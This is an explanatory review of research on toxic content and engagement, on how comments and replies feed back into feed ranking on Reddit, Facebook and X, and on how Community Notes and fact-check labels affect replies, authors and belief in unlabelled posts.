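Seeing two comments once is a weak treatment. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) tested a stronger one in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, forthcoming in the *American Economic Review*. They recruited 742 people, mostly through Twitter advertisements in July 2022, to install a browser extension described only as something that might improve social media. For the first two weeks, the extension only collected data. For the next six weeks, it hid toxic text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from about half the participants, without telling them.

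"Toxic" here means rude or disrespectful enough to make someone leave a discussion. Software estimated what fraction of people would apply that label to each post, comment or reply, and the extension hid everything above 0.3. It hid about 7% of what the platforms tried to show, usually in under half a second. Because the extension worked inside the browser, the platforms had no direct sign of what it was doing, and they kept supplying both groups with equally toxic material.

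People with the filter spent 1.3 fewer minutes a day on Facebook, a drop of 9%, and 0.6 fewer minutes a day on YouTube, a drop of 7%. Their time on Twitter showed no clear change. Facebook served them 27% fewer advertisements because they scrolled past fewer posts. They also opened 24% fewer comment sections on Facebook and 13% fewer on Twitter.

Participants spent 1.8 more minutes a day on 38 other sites that the extension didn't filter, mainly other social media such as Reddit. The estimates for the three filtered platforms add up to a loss of about 2.3 minutes a day, so most of the lost time went to these other sites. This suggests that a platform that cleaned up its comments would lose part of its audience to competitors that hadn't.

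The average toxicity of participants' own posts and comments also fell, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter. Rösner, Winter and Krämer had found no such imitation after a single reading, but six weeks of exposure may be a better test. The measure covers only days on which people wrote something, so the drop could also reflect a change in when they chose to write.

The results on writing hold up when the analysis accounts for similarities between each person's days, but the engagement results become weaker. Under that stricter test, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues still find a drop in engagement on Facebook and a less certain one for the three platforms combined. They don't report that the separate drops on Twitter and YouTube remain.

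A follow-up survey experiment with 4,120 people suggests that engagement is a poor guide to enjoyment, so the drop in use doesn't show that the filter made the sites worse. Participants transcribed a post and could open its comments for no extra pay. Some saw a complaint about hating Mondays, and others saw the same sentence with "Black people" in place of "Mondays". The hateful version made them 9.4 percentage points more likely to open the comments, but they rated it less entertaining, at 24 out of 100 against 35. They also asked for about 60 cents more to transcribe a hundred posts like it, though this difference loses statistical significance when the analysis excludes a pilot group.

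### Worse mental health with fewer insults

*Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) found that hiding toxic content made people feel worse. If toxic content makes people click on things they don't enjoy, hiding it should have made them feel better.

A similar extension ran on Facebook, X and Reddit in two waves, one during the 2024 American election campaign and one in the summer of 2025. It hid toxic posts and comments for 60% of participants. The rest were split into two comparison groups. The extension hid nothing for one group and a similar amount of randomly chosen content for the other. If people feel worse merely because posts go missing, the group with randomly hidden content should feel worse too.

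Participants answered standard questionnaires on anxiety and depression symptoms before the filter began and again after six weeks. In the filtered group, an index combining the two scores worsened by 0.15 standard deviations relative to the comparison groups, equivalent to 0.7 points out of 21 for anxiety and about 1 point out of 27 for depression. The share of people above the usual cut-off for moderate symptoms on either scale rose by 12 percentage points, and 31% of the sample had been above it at the start. Random hiding had no detectable effect.

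The leading explanation for the harm is loneliness, which rose by 0.34 standard deviations. People argue rudely about things that matter to them, so a filter that removes the rudeness also keeps people from seeing that their friends are angry and what they are angry about. This fits the finding that the harm was larger for people whose feeds contained more posts from ordinary acquaintances, and close to zero for people who mainly used Reddit, where strangers gather around topics. It also fits the political pattern. When the researchers could identify the political side of a toxic post, it was usually the reader's own, and a lot of what the filter removed was allies being rude about opponents.

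The finding needs replication before anyone bases policy on it. The researchers enrolled 1,394 people but could analyse only the 664 who had used the extension and completed the second survey, although dropping out was unrelated to treatment. The loneliness figure comes from the second wave alone, and a broader estimate that also uses later answers from the first wave is 0.21. The result also seems to conflict with experiments that paid people to leave Facebook and found modest improvements in well-being. Both can be true, since leaving Facebook removes envy and wasted time as well as insults.

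In the worked example in the first section, reading the nasty comments under post A was worth −1.0. This study is a reason to measure that value, including whether it is negative, because some hostile threads may have positive value for people who know the participants.

### What the filters can't separate

Neither extension study can show how much of its effect came from comments, because neither had a group with toxic comments hidden but toxic posts left in place, or the reverse.

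The extensions' design made it even harder to separate the effect of hiding posts from the effect of hiding comments. In the six-week engagement study, hiding a Facebook or Twitter post also removed the comments visible with it, including harmless ones, and hiding a comment removed its visible replies. Before the filter began, comments made up 35% of the content participants saw on Facebook and 30% on Twitter, so either posts or comments could account for much of the result.

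People opened fewer comment sections, perhaps because they found tamer comments and lost interest, or perhaps because they never saw the provocative posts that would have made them look. The survey experiment supports the second explanation, since it kept the comments identical and changed only the post.

YouTube comes closest to a clean test of the effect of comments. Its main items are videos, so the extension hid only comments and replies there, and time on the site fell by 7%. But the extension also filtered the same people's Facebook and Twitter feeds during those weeks, which may have affected their YouTube use. The YouTube estimate is also among the less robust ones.

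The same problem affects the mental health study's explanation as well as its main result. The researchers left comments out of the measures of acquaintances and political sides, so that evidence comes only from posts. Losing friends' angry posts could make people lonely while losing strangers' angry comments does them good, and the overall estimate would not separate the two effects.

Donati and Song separate the comments from the post, but only in a narrow setting. Their threads had two comments and never grew, their posts were advertisements on one divisive subject, and most people saw them once. Nobody has yet shown how weeks of reading toxic threads, as opposed to toxic posts, affect a regular user.

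### How many people open the comments

The obvious objection is that hardly anyone reads comments, so their effects can't matter much. Estimates of how many people do vary enormously with the method:

| Setting | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Donati and Song's survey | People who say they read comments at least sometimes | 86% |
| Paid transcription task | Participants who opened the comments under the second post | 34% |
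| Browser records, Facebook | Comment sections opened per 100 items in the feed | about 5 |
| Browser records, Twitter | Comment sections opened per 100 items in the feed | about 3.5 |
| Facebook advertisements with comments | Viewers who opened the post and did nothing else | 0.3% |

The two middle rows are approximate because they come from dividing the average daily numbers that Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues report, but they are the best guide to ordinary use. The survey figure is about people and the others are about single posts, which explains most of the apparent conflict. Someone who opens one comment section for every twenty posts will open several in a long session and can truthfully say they read comments often.

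The figure for advertisements is low partly because of how Donati and Song had to calculate it. Facebook doesn't report how many people open the comments, so they took all clicks and subtracted those that led to another recorded action. This excludes anyone who opened the comments and then reacted or followed the link. Still, the true rate for the version with opposing comments can't be much above 0.57%, because only that share of viewers did anything at all.

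Opposing comments produced 3.1 more link clicks per 10,000 viewers than supportive ones. Viewers could see which kind of comments a post had only by opening it, and between 30 and 57 in every 10,000 did. The effect of the two short comments was therefore much larger among people who opened the post, at roughly 5 to 10 more clicks per 100.

People can also see comments without clicking. Facebook can show up to two beneath a post in the ordinary feed. It does not do this for advertisements, so the Facebook experiment probably understates how many people see comments under a friend's post.

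The objection still has force, because in the worked example ranking by item score picks the wrong post only if more than about 17% of viewers open the comments. If 5% open them, the difference between the two threads averages only 0.06 per person who sees the post. A difference that small can change which post ranks higher only when the two posts are nearly tied.

Opening rates vary widely and systematically around the 5% average, however. In the transcription task, toxic posts drew 18% more people into the comments than milder versions of the same posts. A platform that applied one opening rate to every post would therefore give too little weight to the comments on its most provocative posts.

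## How ranking and comments change each other

The experiments in the previous section controlled the comments to measure their effect on readers. On a live platform, ranking also changes the comments. A post near the top of a feed has more viewers, so more people comment on it. If the platform treats comments as a sign of a good post, it moves the post higher, and even more people see it. An argument in the comments can therefore increase the number of people who see the post.

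### When the loop grows and when it fades

The loop has four steps:

1. A higher rank brings a post more viewers.
2. Some of those viewers write comments.
3. The comments raise the post's score.
4. The higher score raises its rank.

How much this matters depends on how many further comments one extra comment brings by going round the loop once. Call that number g. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 extra comments lift a post far enough to reach 500 more viewers. If one viewer in 100 comments, those viewers write 5 comments, so g is 0.5. The 5 comments bring 2.5 more, and so on, until the total reaches

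10 / (1 − 0.5) = 20

The loop doubles the original boost and then dies out. If instead one in 40 viewers writes a comment, the same 500 viewers write 12.5 comments, so g is 1.25 and each round is larger than the last.

Growth like that can't last, because g falls as a post rises. A post in first place can't rise any further, most of the people who might comment have soon seen it, and many ranking rules lower posts as they age. The loop should therefore be strongest early in a post's life, when a few comments could move one of two equally good posts above the other.

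Ranking and comments can affect each other across a whole audience or for one person. Reddit, a site where people post and discuss links, has feeds that show everyone the same order, so one person's activity can move a post for everybody. X makes separate predictions for each person, so it can use someone's reply as evidence of what they reply to and then show them more posts of the same kind.

Comments can also raise a post's score when the score doesn't count them, for example by bringing the post more clicks. Opposing comments increased clicks in Donati and Song's experiment.

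### What first place is worth on Reddit

Simply comparing high and low posts exaggerates the effect of rank, because posts reach the top partly by being the ones people want to talk about. Moehring (2023), in *Personalized Rankings and User Engagement*, got round this problem with the help of Reddit's own code, which the company published until 2017. The code gives the exact rule for ordering posts within a community:

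s = sign(u) × log₁₀(max(|u|, 1)) − a / 45,000

Here u is the number of upvotes minus downvotes, and a is the post's age in seconds. Because of the logarithm, going from 10 net votes to 100 adds as much to the score as going from 100 to 1,000. A post loses one point every 45,000 seconds, or 12.5 hours. A ten-hour-old post with 1,000 net votes scores 3 − 0.80 = 2.20. A one-hour-old post with 200 net votes scores 2.30 − 0.08 = 2.22 and ranks above it.

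When two posts have nearly equal scores, a tiny difference decides which one ranks higher. A regression discontinuity design compares cases just on either side of such a cutoff. It works here if posts that narrowly win the higher rank are otherwise like posts that narrowly miss it. To make that more likely, Moehring estimated the effect for pairs that also matched in age and votes.

The data came from about 31,000 archived copies of Reddit pages. Moehring was mainly interested in the politics community, but the estimates also use communities for other news, from sport to science. Reddit adds random noise to the vote counts it displays, so Moehring left out pairs whose scores were too close to tell apart reliably.

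Moving from second place to first brought a post 43.6% more comments over the next 20 minutes. Moving from third to second brought about 27% more, and from eleventh to tenth about 8%. A raw comparison of posts in first and second place would have suggested 144%, so more than half of the apparent advantage came from differences between the posts themselves. The 43.6% estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of roughly 10% to 90%, but the estimates for the next few places are more precise and also clearly positive.

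When one post moves up to first place, another drops to second, so these estimates can't show whether the community writes more comments overall or just writes them on different posts.

Moehring's result covers the first two steps of the loop. The third step works differently under this rule because the formula has no term for comments, so a comment could affect a post's rank only by changing how people voted.

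The formula also explains why the loop dies out. To keep its score, a post must multiply its net votes by ten every 12.5 hours, or grow them by about 20% an hour. A post with 1,000 net votes needs about 200 more in the next hour, and a post with 10,000 needs about 2,000, so even the most popular post eventually runs out of new voters.

Moehring also built a model of users' choices to simulate a feed that ranked articles by how many comments they would attract. In the simulation, the share of comments with a negative tone rose slightly for the average user. With a personalised feed, it rose most for users who preferred publishers with low credibility ratings. Ranking can therefore change the tone of discussion by changing which articles people discuss, even if they respond to each article as before.

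A platform could use the same mechanism to promote credible publishers. In the model, pushing this as far as possible reduced the total number of comments by 5.0%. A milder version reduced it by 2.0% and raised the share of the average user's comments that went to highly credible publishers by 6.8 percentage points. Nobody has used these simulated feeds, and real publishers might change what they write in response.

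### Reddit's most visible feed

Comments may affect ranking more directly on r/popular, a feed that collects the most active posts from across Reddit and shows them to everyone in the same order. Reddit doesn't publish the full formula, but Chan, Choi and colleagues think it probably includes how fast comments arrive, along with votes and the post's age (*Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media*, 2026).

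The researchers recorded the top 100 posts every two minutes from March 2022 to February 2023, then analysed a random sample of 10,000 posts, which appeared in about 1.5 million of these records. They counted a comment as "undesired" if software classed it as toxic or if someone had removed it before an archive could save it.

The first analysis used regressions to estimate how each feature of a post relates to its later position, holding the other recorded features constant. The table gives the change in a post's odds of still being near the top two minutes later, where odds are the chance of staying divided by the chance of leaving.

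| If this doubles | Odds of being in the top 50 | Top 25 | Top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes in the last 10 minutes | +161% | +125% | +75% |
| All comments so far | +92% | +105% | +84% |
| Comments in the last 10 minutes | +19% | +24% | +28% |
| Undesired share of all comments | +3% | +5% | +17% |

Recent comments also predicted that a post would climb in the ranking. The share of undesired comments was a weaker predictor than the number of comments, but it was still noticeable in the top ten.

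This was a regression on existing records, not an experiment. A big news story brings comments, votes and a high position all at once, so the results could look much the same if comments had no effect on rank. Doubling a post's net votes was associated with 48% to 57% lower odds of staying near the top, which is a clear warning because it can hardly be a direct effect on a site that rewards upvotes. Chan and colleagues suspect that net votes are correlated with something they didn't measure.

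In an earlier draft, Chan and colleagues (2025) used only regression and reported that posts near the top attracted a slightly larger share of undesired comments. The ratio of undesired comments to other comments fell by 0.064% for each place down the feed, or about 6% over all 100 places.

For the published version, Chan and colleagues added a matched comparison between moments when a post had received more than 11 comments in ten minutes and quieter moments for posts of similar age, rank, title and comment history. The busier posts had 18% higher odds of being in the top ten two minutes later. With 24 comments or more, the odds were 28% higher. They found no clear effect on staying in the top 25 or top 50. More than 11 recent comments also raised the odds of climbing by 11% and lowered the odds of falling by 12%.

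They used the same method to measure how a post's rise in rank affects its comments. Posts that climbed at least one place received 8% more comments over the next two minutes than similar posts that didn't climb, and those that climbed at least five places received 10% more. Undesired comments increased by about 9% and 11%, nearly the same as comments overall, so their share did not change. The introduction to the published paper still includes the older claim about a larger share, but the matched comparison doesn't support it.

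A larger share of undesired comments had no detectable effect on whether a post rose or fell. It raised the odds of staying in the top ten by 13%, but only when nearly a third or more of recent comments were undesired. So r/popular seems to favor posts mainly for the amount of commenting they get. This still helps hostile threads, because a long quarrel can help a post's ranking as much as a long, friendly discussion.

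Matching brings the study closer to an experiment, but it can adjust only for what Chan and colleagues recorded, and they say they can't claim true causality. The study also has interference, as defined in the second section, because a post can climb only by passing another and the comparison group includes posts that fell. Some of the 8% may therefore come from comments that the falling posts lost.

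A rough calculation suggests that the loop on r/popular is weak. Posts keep the same place for 7.5 minutes on average, so about a quarter change place from one record to the next. If half of those rise, a post has about a 13% chance of climbing. A busy spell that raises the odds of climbing by 11% adds a little over one percentage point to that chance, and climbing brings 8% more comments. By lifting posts, a busy spell would therefore add only about 0.1% to the next two minutes' comments. The calculation leaves out the benefit of not falling, and a higher place can last for several minutes, but g would stay far below 1 even if the true effect were many times larger.

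Busy threads keep growing, but mostly for reasons other than their rank. In the regressions, doubling the number of recent comments predicted 62% more ordinary comments over the next two minutes, even at the same rank. People may be replying to one another, or the news may be interesting. Doubling the share of undesired comments similarly predicted 84% more undesired comments, either because insults provoke insults or because some topics attract them from the start.

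The loop may be stronger before a post reaches the top 100. Chan and colleagues could follow posts only while they were in the top 100, and most had hundreds of comments by the time they got there. A post with three comments in a small community has much more room to rise, but the study has no data on that stage.

### Asking readers to check the facts

If comments promote posts, asking people to comment on a false article could spread it further. *Influencing recommendation algorithms to reduce the spread of unreliable news* (Matias, 2023) tested this in a field experiment on 1,104 discussions of articles from unreliable sources in Reddit's r/worldnews community. Some discussions, chosen at random, opened with a message encouraging readers to fact-check the article in the comments.

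Readers did more fact-checking, and the articles' vote scores fell. The articles also dropped in rank, by as much as 25 places on average, instead of being promoted as feared. The first page of a Reddit community lists about 25 posts, so a drop of that size can take an article off that page.

It was hard to predict whether the message would raise or lower the article's rank because it could affect rank in several ways. More comments would lift the article if the ranking system counted them. A lively discussion might also draw in readers who then upvoted the article, perhaps to bring the corrections to more people. But readers who learned that the story was unreliable might downvote it or decide not to upvote it. Predicting the result would have required knowing the ranking rule, how fact-checkers vote, and how other readers respond to the fact-checkers' findings.

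The ranking rule in Reddit's published code may help explain the result. If it applied to these discussions, the extra comments had no direct effect on an article's rank, but the lost votes lowered it substantially. Halving an article's net votes lowers its ranking score by 0.30 points, as much as making the article almost four hours older. The lower rank then brings fewer viewers and fewer new votes, which lowers the rank further.

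The same message might have the opposite effect elsewhere. On a feed that rewards comments directly, fact-checkers could promote the article they were correcting unless their effect on votes outweighed the boost from their comments. Matias's experiment measured the combined result of these effects in one community, which is what its moderators needed to know, but it doesn't show which effect would be larger on another platform.

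### Facebook's points for comments

In January 2018, Facebook changed its News Feed to promote "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said the aim was to improve people's well-being by encouraging them to interact with friends and family instead of passively watching videos. According to internal documents, the company also made the change because comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and it feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook.

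Hagey and Horwitz, in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, described those documents in the Wall Street Journal in 2021. Facebook measured the success of the change with points:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction such as an angry face, reshare without text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

The points also depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Hagey and Horwitz mention no adjustment for whether a comment was kind or hostile. They describe the points as a measure of success, so they may not be the exact weights that ranked the feed.

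One part of the new system, called "downstream MSI", looked beyond the person who would see the post first. It promoted a post if people were likely to comment on it or share it as it passed along a chain of reshares. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a viewer has a 10% chance of liking a post and a 2% chance of resharing it without text. If the viewer reshares it, 200 friends see it, and 1% of them write a significant comment. Using the points as weights, the like is worth 0.1 points and the reshare is worth another 0.1. The expected comments from friends are worth

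0.02 × 200 × 0.01 × 30 = 1.2 points

The people further down the chain therefore contribute six times as much to the score as the viewer's own like and reshare combined. Unlike X's published formula, downstream MSI accounted for a post's effects on other people. But it counted a quarrel among them as a benefit, so it could make the problem worse than a score that ignored them would.

#### What Facebook measured

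Tests in August 2018 showed that the change did much of what the company wanted. People spent less time on Facebook, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the decline in comments slowed and the number of people using Facebook each day mostly improved. One memo reported that users found content from close connections more meaningful than content from distant acquaintances. But in repeated surveys that summer, many users said their feeds had got worse.

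Facebook's researchers also found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. People may always have reshared such posts more, so this alone doesn't show that the new ranking caused the problem. In later tests, Facebook reduced the role of downstream MSI for civic and health information, and false content spread less. Facebook made the change for those topics in the spring of 2020. The tests are direct evidence that the downstream term promoted some harmful posts, though Hagey and Horwitz don't give the size of the effect, and the tests concerned false content rather than angry comments.

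#### What publishers and parties reported

The best-known complaints came from people with something to gain or lose. In autumn 2018, Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed Facebook about a post titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". It had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If all 16,000 comments had counted as significant, they would have been worth 480,000 points, the same as 480,000 likes. Peretti wrote that BuzzFeed's staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform".

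BuzzFeed had a reason to complain, since its traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of that year. But its account fits the scoring system, and Facebook's own data scientists cited it in a memo about the change's "unhealthy side effects".

Political parties told Facebook similar stories. A Polish party's social media team estimated that the new algorithm had moved its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Parties in Spain said that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints in Taiwan and India. The parties were describing their own behaviour and had a reason to blame the algorithm for it, although admitting to negative campaigning also reflected badly on them.

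In Spain, insults and threats on public Facebook pages about politics and society rose by 43% over 15 months, according to the security firm Constella Intelligence. This is weak evidence that Facebook's ranking change caused the rise, because the period began before the change, during the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, and there is no comparison with pages that the change didn't affect.

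Research on another platform is a reason for caution about how readily politicians follow these incentives. Ramaswamy and Bailey (2026), in *Does User Engagement Shape Congressional Candidates’ Issue Agendas on Twitter?*, analysed over 3.4 million tweets from candidates in the 2020 and 2022 American elections. Divisive topics such as guns and abortion attracted much more engagement than the topics voters cared about most. Yet even the candidates who gained most from divisive topics were no more likely to discuss them. This doesn't refute the European parties, because the study looked at which topics candidates chose, while the Polish party described a change of tone. It does show that people can know what a ranking system rewards and still do something else. (A later section discusses systems that themselves learn to exploit such loops.)

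#### How Facebook replied

Facebook's staff proposed extending the 2020 change beyond civic and health content. According to an internal memo by Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on these problems, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but would not launch it if it caused a "material tradeoff" with MSI, the measure that had helped to create the problem.

Lars Backstrom, a Facebook vice president of engineering, told Hagey and Horwitz that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation and that the company had a team to limit the damage. Andy Stone, a spokesman, pointed out that political divisions in America were growing long before Facebook existed. That is a fair objection to blaming the ranking change for polarisation as a whole, but it doesn't address the finding that downstream MSI helped false posts to spread. In August 2021, Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave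 less weight to the chance that someone would comment on or share political content. Backstrom said that for sensitive topics such as politics, the downsides of relying on engagement had come to outweigh the benefits.

### What a reply says about the person who writes it

On X, the main question is whether people's replies reliably show what they want to see. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 715 American users who installed a browser extension in September and October 2024. Participants filled in a questionnaire about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and security, and a language model judged which of these values each post in their feeds expressed.

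The researchers ranked the values by how important they were to each person and compared that order with the order of values in different sets of posts. A correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. The values in posts from accounts people followed had a correlation of 0.30 with people's own values, so people had chosen accounts that broadly suited them. But among those posts, the values the algorithm amplified had a correlation of −0.15.

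The participants' own behaviour suggests a reason:

| Compared with people's stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |
| Posts the algorithm amplified | −0.23 | −0.04 |

People liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, but whether they replied to a post had almost no relation to those values. This makes sense if people often reply to object. In that case, a system that treats a reply as a strong sign of interest will show them more posts they object to, and they may reply to those as well.

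Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded reactions, but in X's 2023 code, a predicted reply counted 27 times as much as a predicted like. If the predictions matched the recorded rates and every other reaction counted as a like, replies would supply about two thirds of the total score. With the August 2026 weights, where the ratio is ten to one, they would supply about 42%. Both figures are slightly too high because reposts also count for more than likes.

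Epstein and colleagues present the loop as a possible explanation that still needs testing. They didn't change anyone's feed or follow people for long enough to see whether replying to a post led to more posts like it. The evidence on replies is also thin, because 6.8% of the 961 usable reactions, which came from 149 people, is only about 65 replies. The data come from 2024, before X introduced its current ranking model. The main finding about amplification is firmer. A replication again found a negative correlation for Democrats (−0.20), though the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive (0.04).

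X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, gave some support to the explanation after the study came out. In a post quoted in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Bier wrote that the reply predictor had been the biggest reason people saw "ragebait", or posts designed to make them angry. X had known that angry replies were causing people to see more of it. Bier said this was no longer true, because the company had recently multiplied the reply prediction by 15 for posts by friends, which cut ragebait by about a factor of ten.

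Bier had an interest in presenting the problem as solved, and his post included no data or definition of ragebait. But his admission that replies had caused the problem is useful evidence, because he is an insider and it goes against the company's interest. The fix is also plausible, because people probably reply to friends for friendlier reasons. However, it changes only whose posts benefit from replies, and an angry reply still counts in a post's favour. Facebook's 2018 system also distinguished friends from strangers, and its users found posts from close connections more meaningful. According to Hagey and Horwitz, the harm from rewarding comments and reshares outweighed that benefit.

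## Fact-checks and labels that affect more than the labelled post

Platforms can also attach fact-checks to posts. On X, volunteers in the Community Notes system write short notes about posts they consider misleading and rate each other's notes. According to the University of Rochester's *The most effective online fact-checkers?*, a note becomes public when its helpfulness score reaches 0.4, and the scoring favours agreement among raters who have disagreed in the past. A note could therefore stay hidden even if 200 people from one political camp like it, while another could appear with the support of 30 people from both camps.

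Each note is scored on how helpful raters find it. The score does not include the note's effects on replies, the author's later posts or posts without notes.

Most proposed notes never become public. By April 2023, volunteers had proposed notes on 45,664 posts, but X had displayed one on only about 10% of them. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that 30.2% of displayed notes later disappeared, and that notes on posts about politics or health were more likely to do so.

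### Angrier replies

Replies to misleading posts on X get angrier once a fact-checking note appears. Researchers measured this using 2.2 million direct replies to 1,841 such posts written between December 2022 and April 2023. Only people who replied after the note appeared saw it with the post. The main analysis compared replies from the 16 hours before and after it appeared, for posts with at least five replies in each period. Software estimated the probability that each reply expressed a given emotion.

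Average estimated anger rose by 13.2%, from 0.154 to 0.174, and disgust rose by 4.7%. Moral outrage rose by 16.0%, but the researchers defined it as anger multiplied by disgust, so this isn't a separate finding.

This is a regression discontinuity, like Moehring's study of Reddit, but the cutoff is the moment the note appeared. Emotions in the replies had been stable beforehand, which supports the assumption that nothing else changed at that moment. But a note may change who replies as well as what they write. If an author's fans stop replying and critics arrive, the thread gets angrier without anyone changing their tone.

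Notes arrive too late to affect most replies. The average delay was 52.5 hours, and on average 82% of a post's replies came before its note.

Notes probably reduce a misleading post's audience. Earlier research reviewed in *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (Chuai, Renault and colleagues, 2026) found that notes substantially cut reposts and other engagement. Angrier replies could in principle bring the post more viewers, since X's formula scores a post higher if users are likely to reply.

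### What authors do after a note

*Can Crowdchecking Curb Misinformation?*, by Gao, Zhang and Rui, found that a public note made authors 32% more likely to delete the post. The paper studied 264,600 posts from the summer of 2024 and early 2025, comparing those whose notes scored just above 0.4, the threshold for a note to become public, with those whose notes scored just below it.

That figure is relative, so if 5% of authors would have deleted their posts anyway, a public note would raise the share to 6.6%. It also describes notes near the cutoff, so a note with overwhelming support might have a different effect. Gao, Zhang and Rui attribute the deletions mainly to concern for reputation and social pressure. Verified users were particularly quick to delete their posts.

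Authors who delete one post may still write others like it. Chuai and colleagues tracked 19,854 accounts for four weeks before and after a note appeared. They compared these with accounts that had written similar posts whose proposed notes stayed hidden, at the same stage after posting. The first public note changed the number of original posts by −0.1% (plausible range −2.7% to +2.6%). The number of posts that a GPT model classed as misleading didn't clearly change either.

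The quarter of accounts with the most misleading earlier posts wrote 10.2% more posts after a note. Their misleading posts increased by an estimated 8.3%, but this increase was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The share of their posts that were misleading didn't detectably change, so they may simply have posted more of everything.

*From Labels to Behaviors* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2025) found instead that labelled authors post less afterwards. If both studies are right, the average drop is probably small, since the range above allows for a fall of less than 3%. Zhou and colleagues also found that the effects depended on an author's popularity, so a different mix of accounts could explain some of the gap. But Chuai and colleagues tested for a difference by follower count and found none.

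The effect on authors' audiences may change over time. Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Crowdsourced Fact-Checking Approach Tackling Misinformation Affect Audience Engagement?*, found that engagement with authors whose posts received notes can rise at first but falls in the long term. In an exploratory analysis, Chuai and colleagues found fewer reposts and replies per later post within the first week.

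### Whether the outrage does any good

Anger at people who spread falsehoods can enforce a norm by punishing lying or carelessness, and the deletions suggest that authors care what others think of them. On this view, angrier replies are part of how a note works.

But the anger may also just be harmful. A note could give people an excuse to attack the author and make the thread more hostile for later readers, without improving what anyone posts. Both views could be right, because a punishment can deter people and still harm bystanders more than the deterrence is worth.

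The evidence so far is mixed on whether the anger reflects a general norm against falsehood or partisans using notes to attack opponents. Anger rose by similar amounts under political and non-political posts, which fits the general norm better, but the extra disgust appeared only under political posts. Chuai and colleagues also found no detectable difference in later posting between authors who received more outraged replies after a note and authors who did not. That counts against the idea that anger deters authors from posting again, but anger could still deter onlookers or prompt the deletions.

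The reply data also don't show whom people are angry at. A furious reply may attack the author, the note or another commenter. Several measurements would help to separate the two views:

| Measurement | Expected if outrage enforces a norm | Expected if it is mainly a harm |
|---|---|---|
| Target of the angry replies | The false claim or the decision to post it | The author's political group, the note or other commenters |
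| Who writes them | People on both political sides | Mostly the author's opponents |
| Replies after a note disappears | Anger fades | Anger continues |
| People who read the thread | They check claims before posting | They post less, whether or not their claims are true |

A platform could also run an experiment that leaves every note in place but, for a random half of noted posts, hides the angriest replies from the author. If those authors deleted their posts less often than the others, the angry replies must have been adding to the note's effect. If both groups deleted equally often, the note would be enough to explain the deletions, and the case for tolerating the anger would rest on its effect on onlookers.

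### What a missing label implies

Labels can also change how people judge posts that don't have one. After the 2016 American election, Facebook began marking some false stories as disputed. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) argued that readers who see such warnings may assume that an unmarked story has passed a check, though most unmarked stories have never been checked.

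A simplified version of their model, in which fact-checkers never make mistakes, shows why this can be a reasonable inference. Let p be a reader's initial belief that a headline is true, and c the share of headlines that the reader thinks someone has checked. A true headline never gets a warning, and a false one escapes with probability 1 − c. By Bayes' rule,

P(true | no warning) = p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − c))

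If a reader expects half of all headlines to be true and fact-checkers label 20% of the false ones, the reader's belief in an unmarked headline rises from 50% to 56%. If fact-checkers label only 2% of the false ones, it rises to 50.5%. If they also mark the headlines they have verified, an unmarked headline is one they haven't checked, and the reader's belief stays at 50%.

Pennycook and colleagues tested the prediction on 5,271 people, who rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines. For some participants, half the false headlines carried a "disputed" warning. On a scale from 0 to 1, the warnings lowered the average rating of the marked headlines from 0.220 to 0.187, but the average for unmarked false headlines rose to 0.229.

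The effects were larger in a second experiment, where 1,568 people said which headlines they would consider sharing and the warning was a red "FALSE" stamp:

| False headlines | Would consider sharing |
|---|---|
| No headlines stamped | 29.8% |
| Stamped "FALSE" | 16.1% |
| Unstamped, while others say "FALSE" | 36.2% |
| Unstamped, while others say "FALSE" or "TRUE" | 26.9% |

As the model predicts, adding "TRUE" stamps removed the implied truth effect. The stamps even reversed it slightly. But they also made people less willing to share true headlines without a stamp, at 35.2% compared with 40.9% when no headlines were stamped.

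### How good labels can raise total belief

Suppose 100 people read a set of false posts, and 30 of those people would believe each post if none were labelled. When some posts are labelled, the number who believe each labelled post falls to 21, but the number who believe each unlabelled post rises to 33. These numbers are invented, but their ratio follows Pennycook and colleagues' finding that the implied truth effect, the rise in belief in unlabelled posts, was about a third as large as the effect of the warning.

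| Posts labelled | Beliefs in labelled posts | Beliefs in unlabelled posts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 10 | 210 | 2,970 | 3,180 |
| 25 | 525 | 2,475 | 3,000 |
| 50 | 1,050 | 1,650 | 2,700 |

With 10 labels, each label reduces belief in the post it is attached to, but total belief in falsehoods still rises by 6%. A platform that compared posts in the same feed would find 21 believers for a labelled post and 33 for an unlabelled one, and conclude that a label removes 12. The direct effect is only 9, because the comparison also counts the 3 believers that each unlabelled post gained when other posts were labelled.

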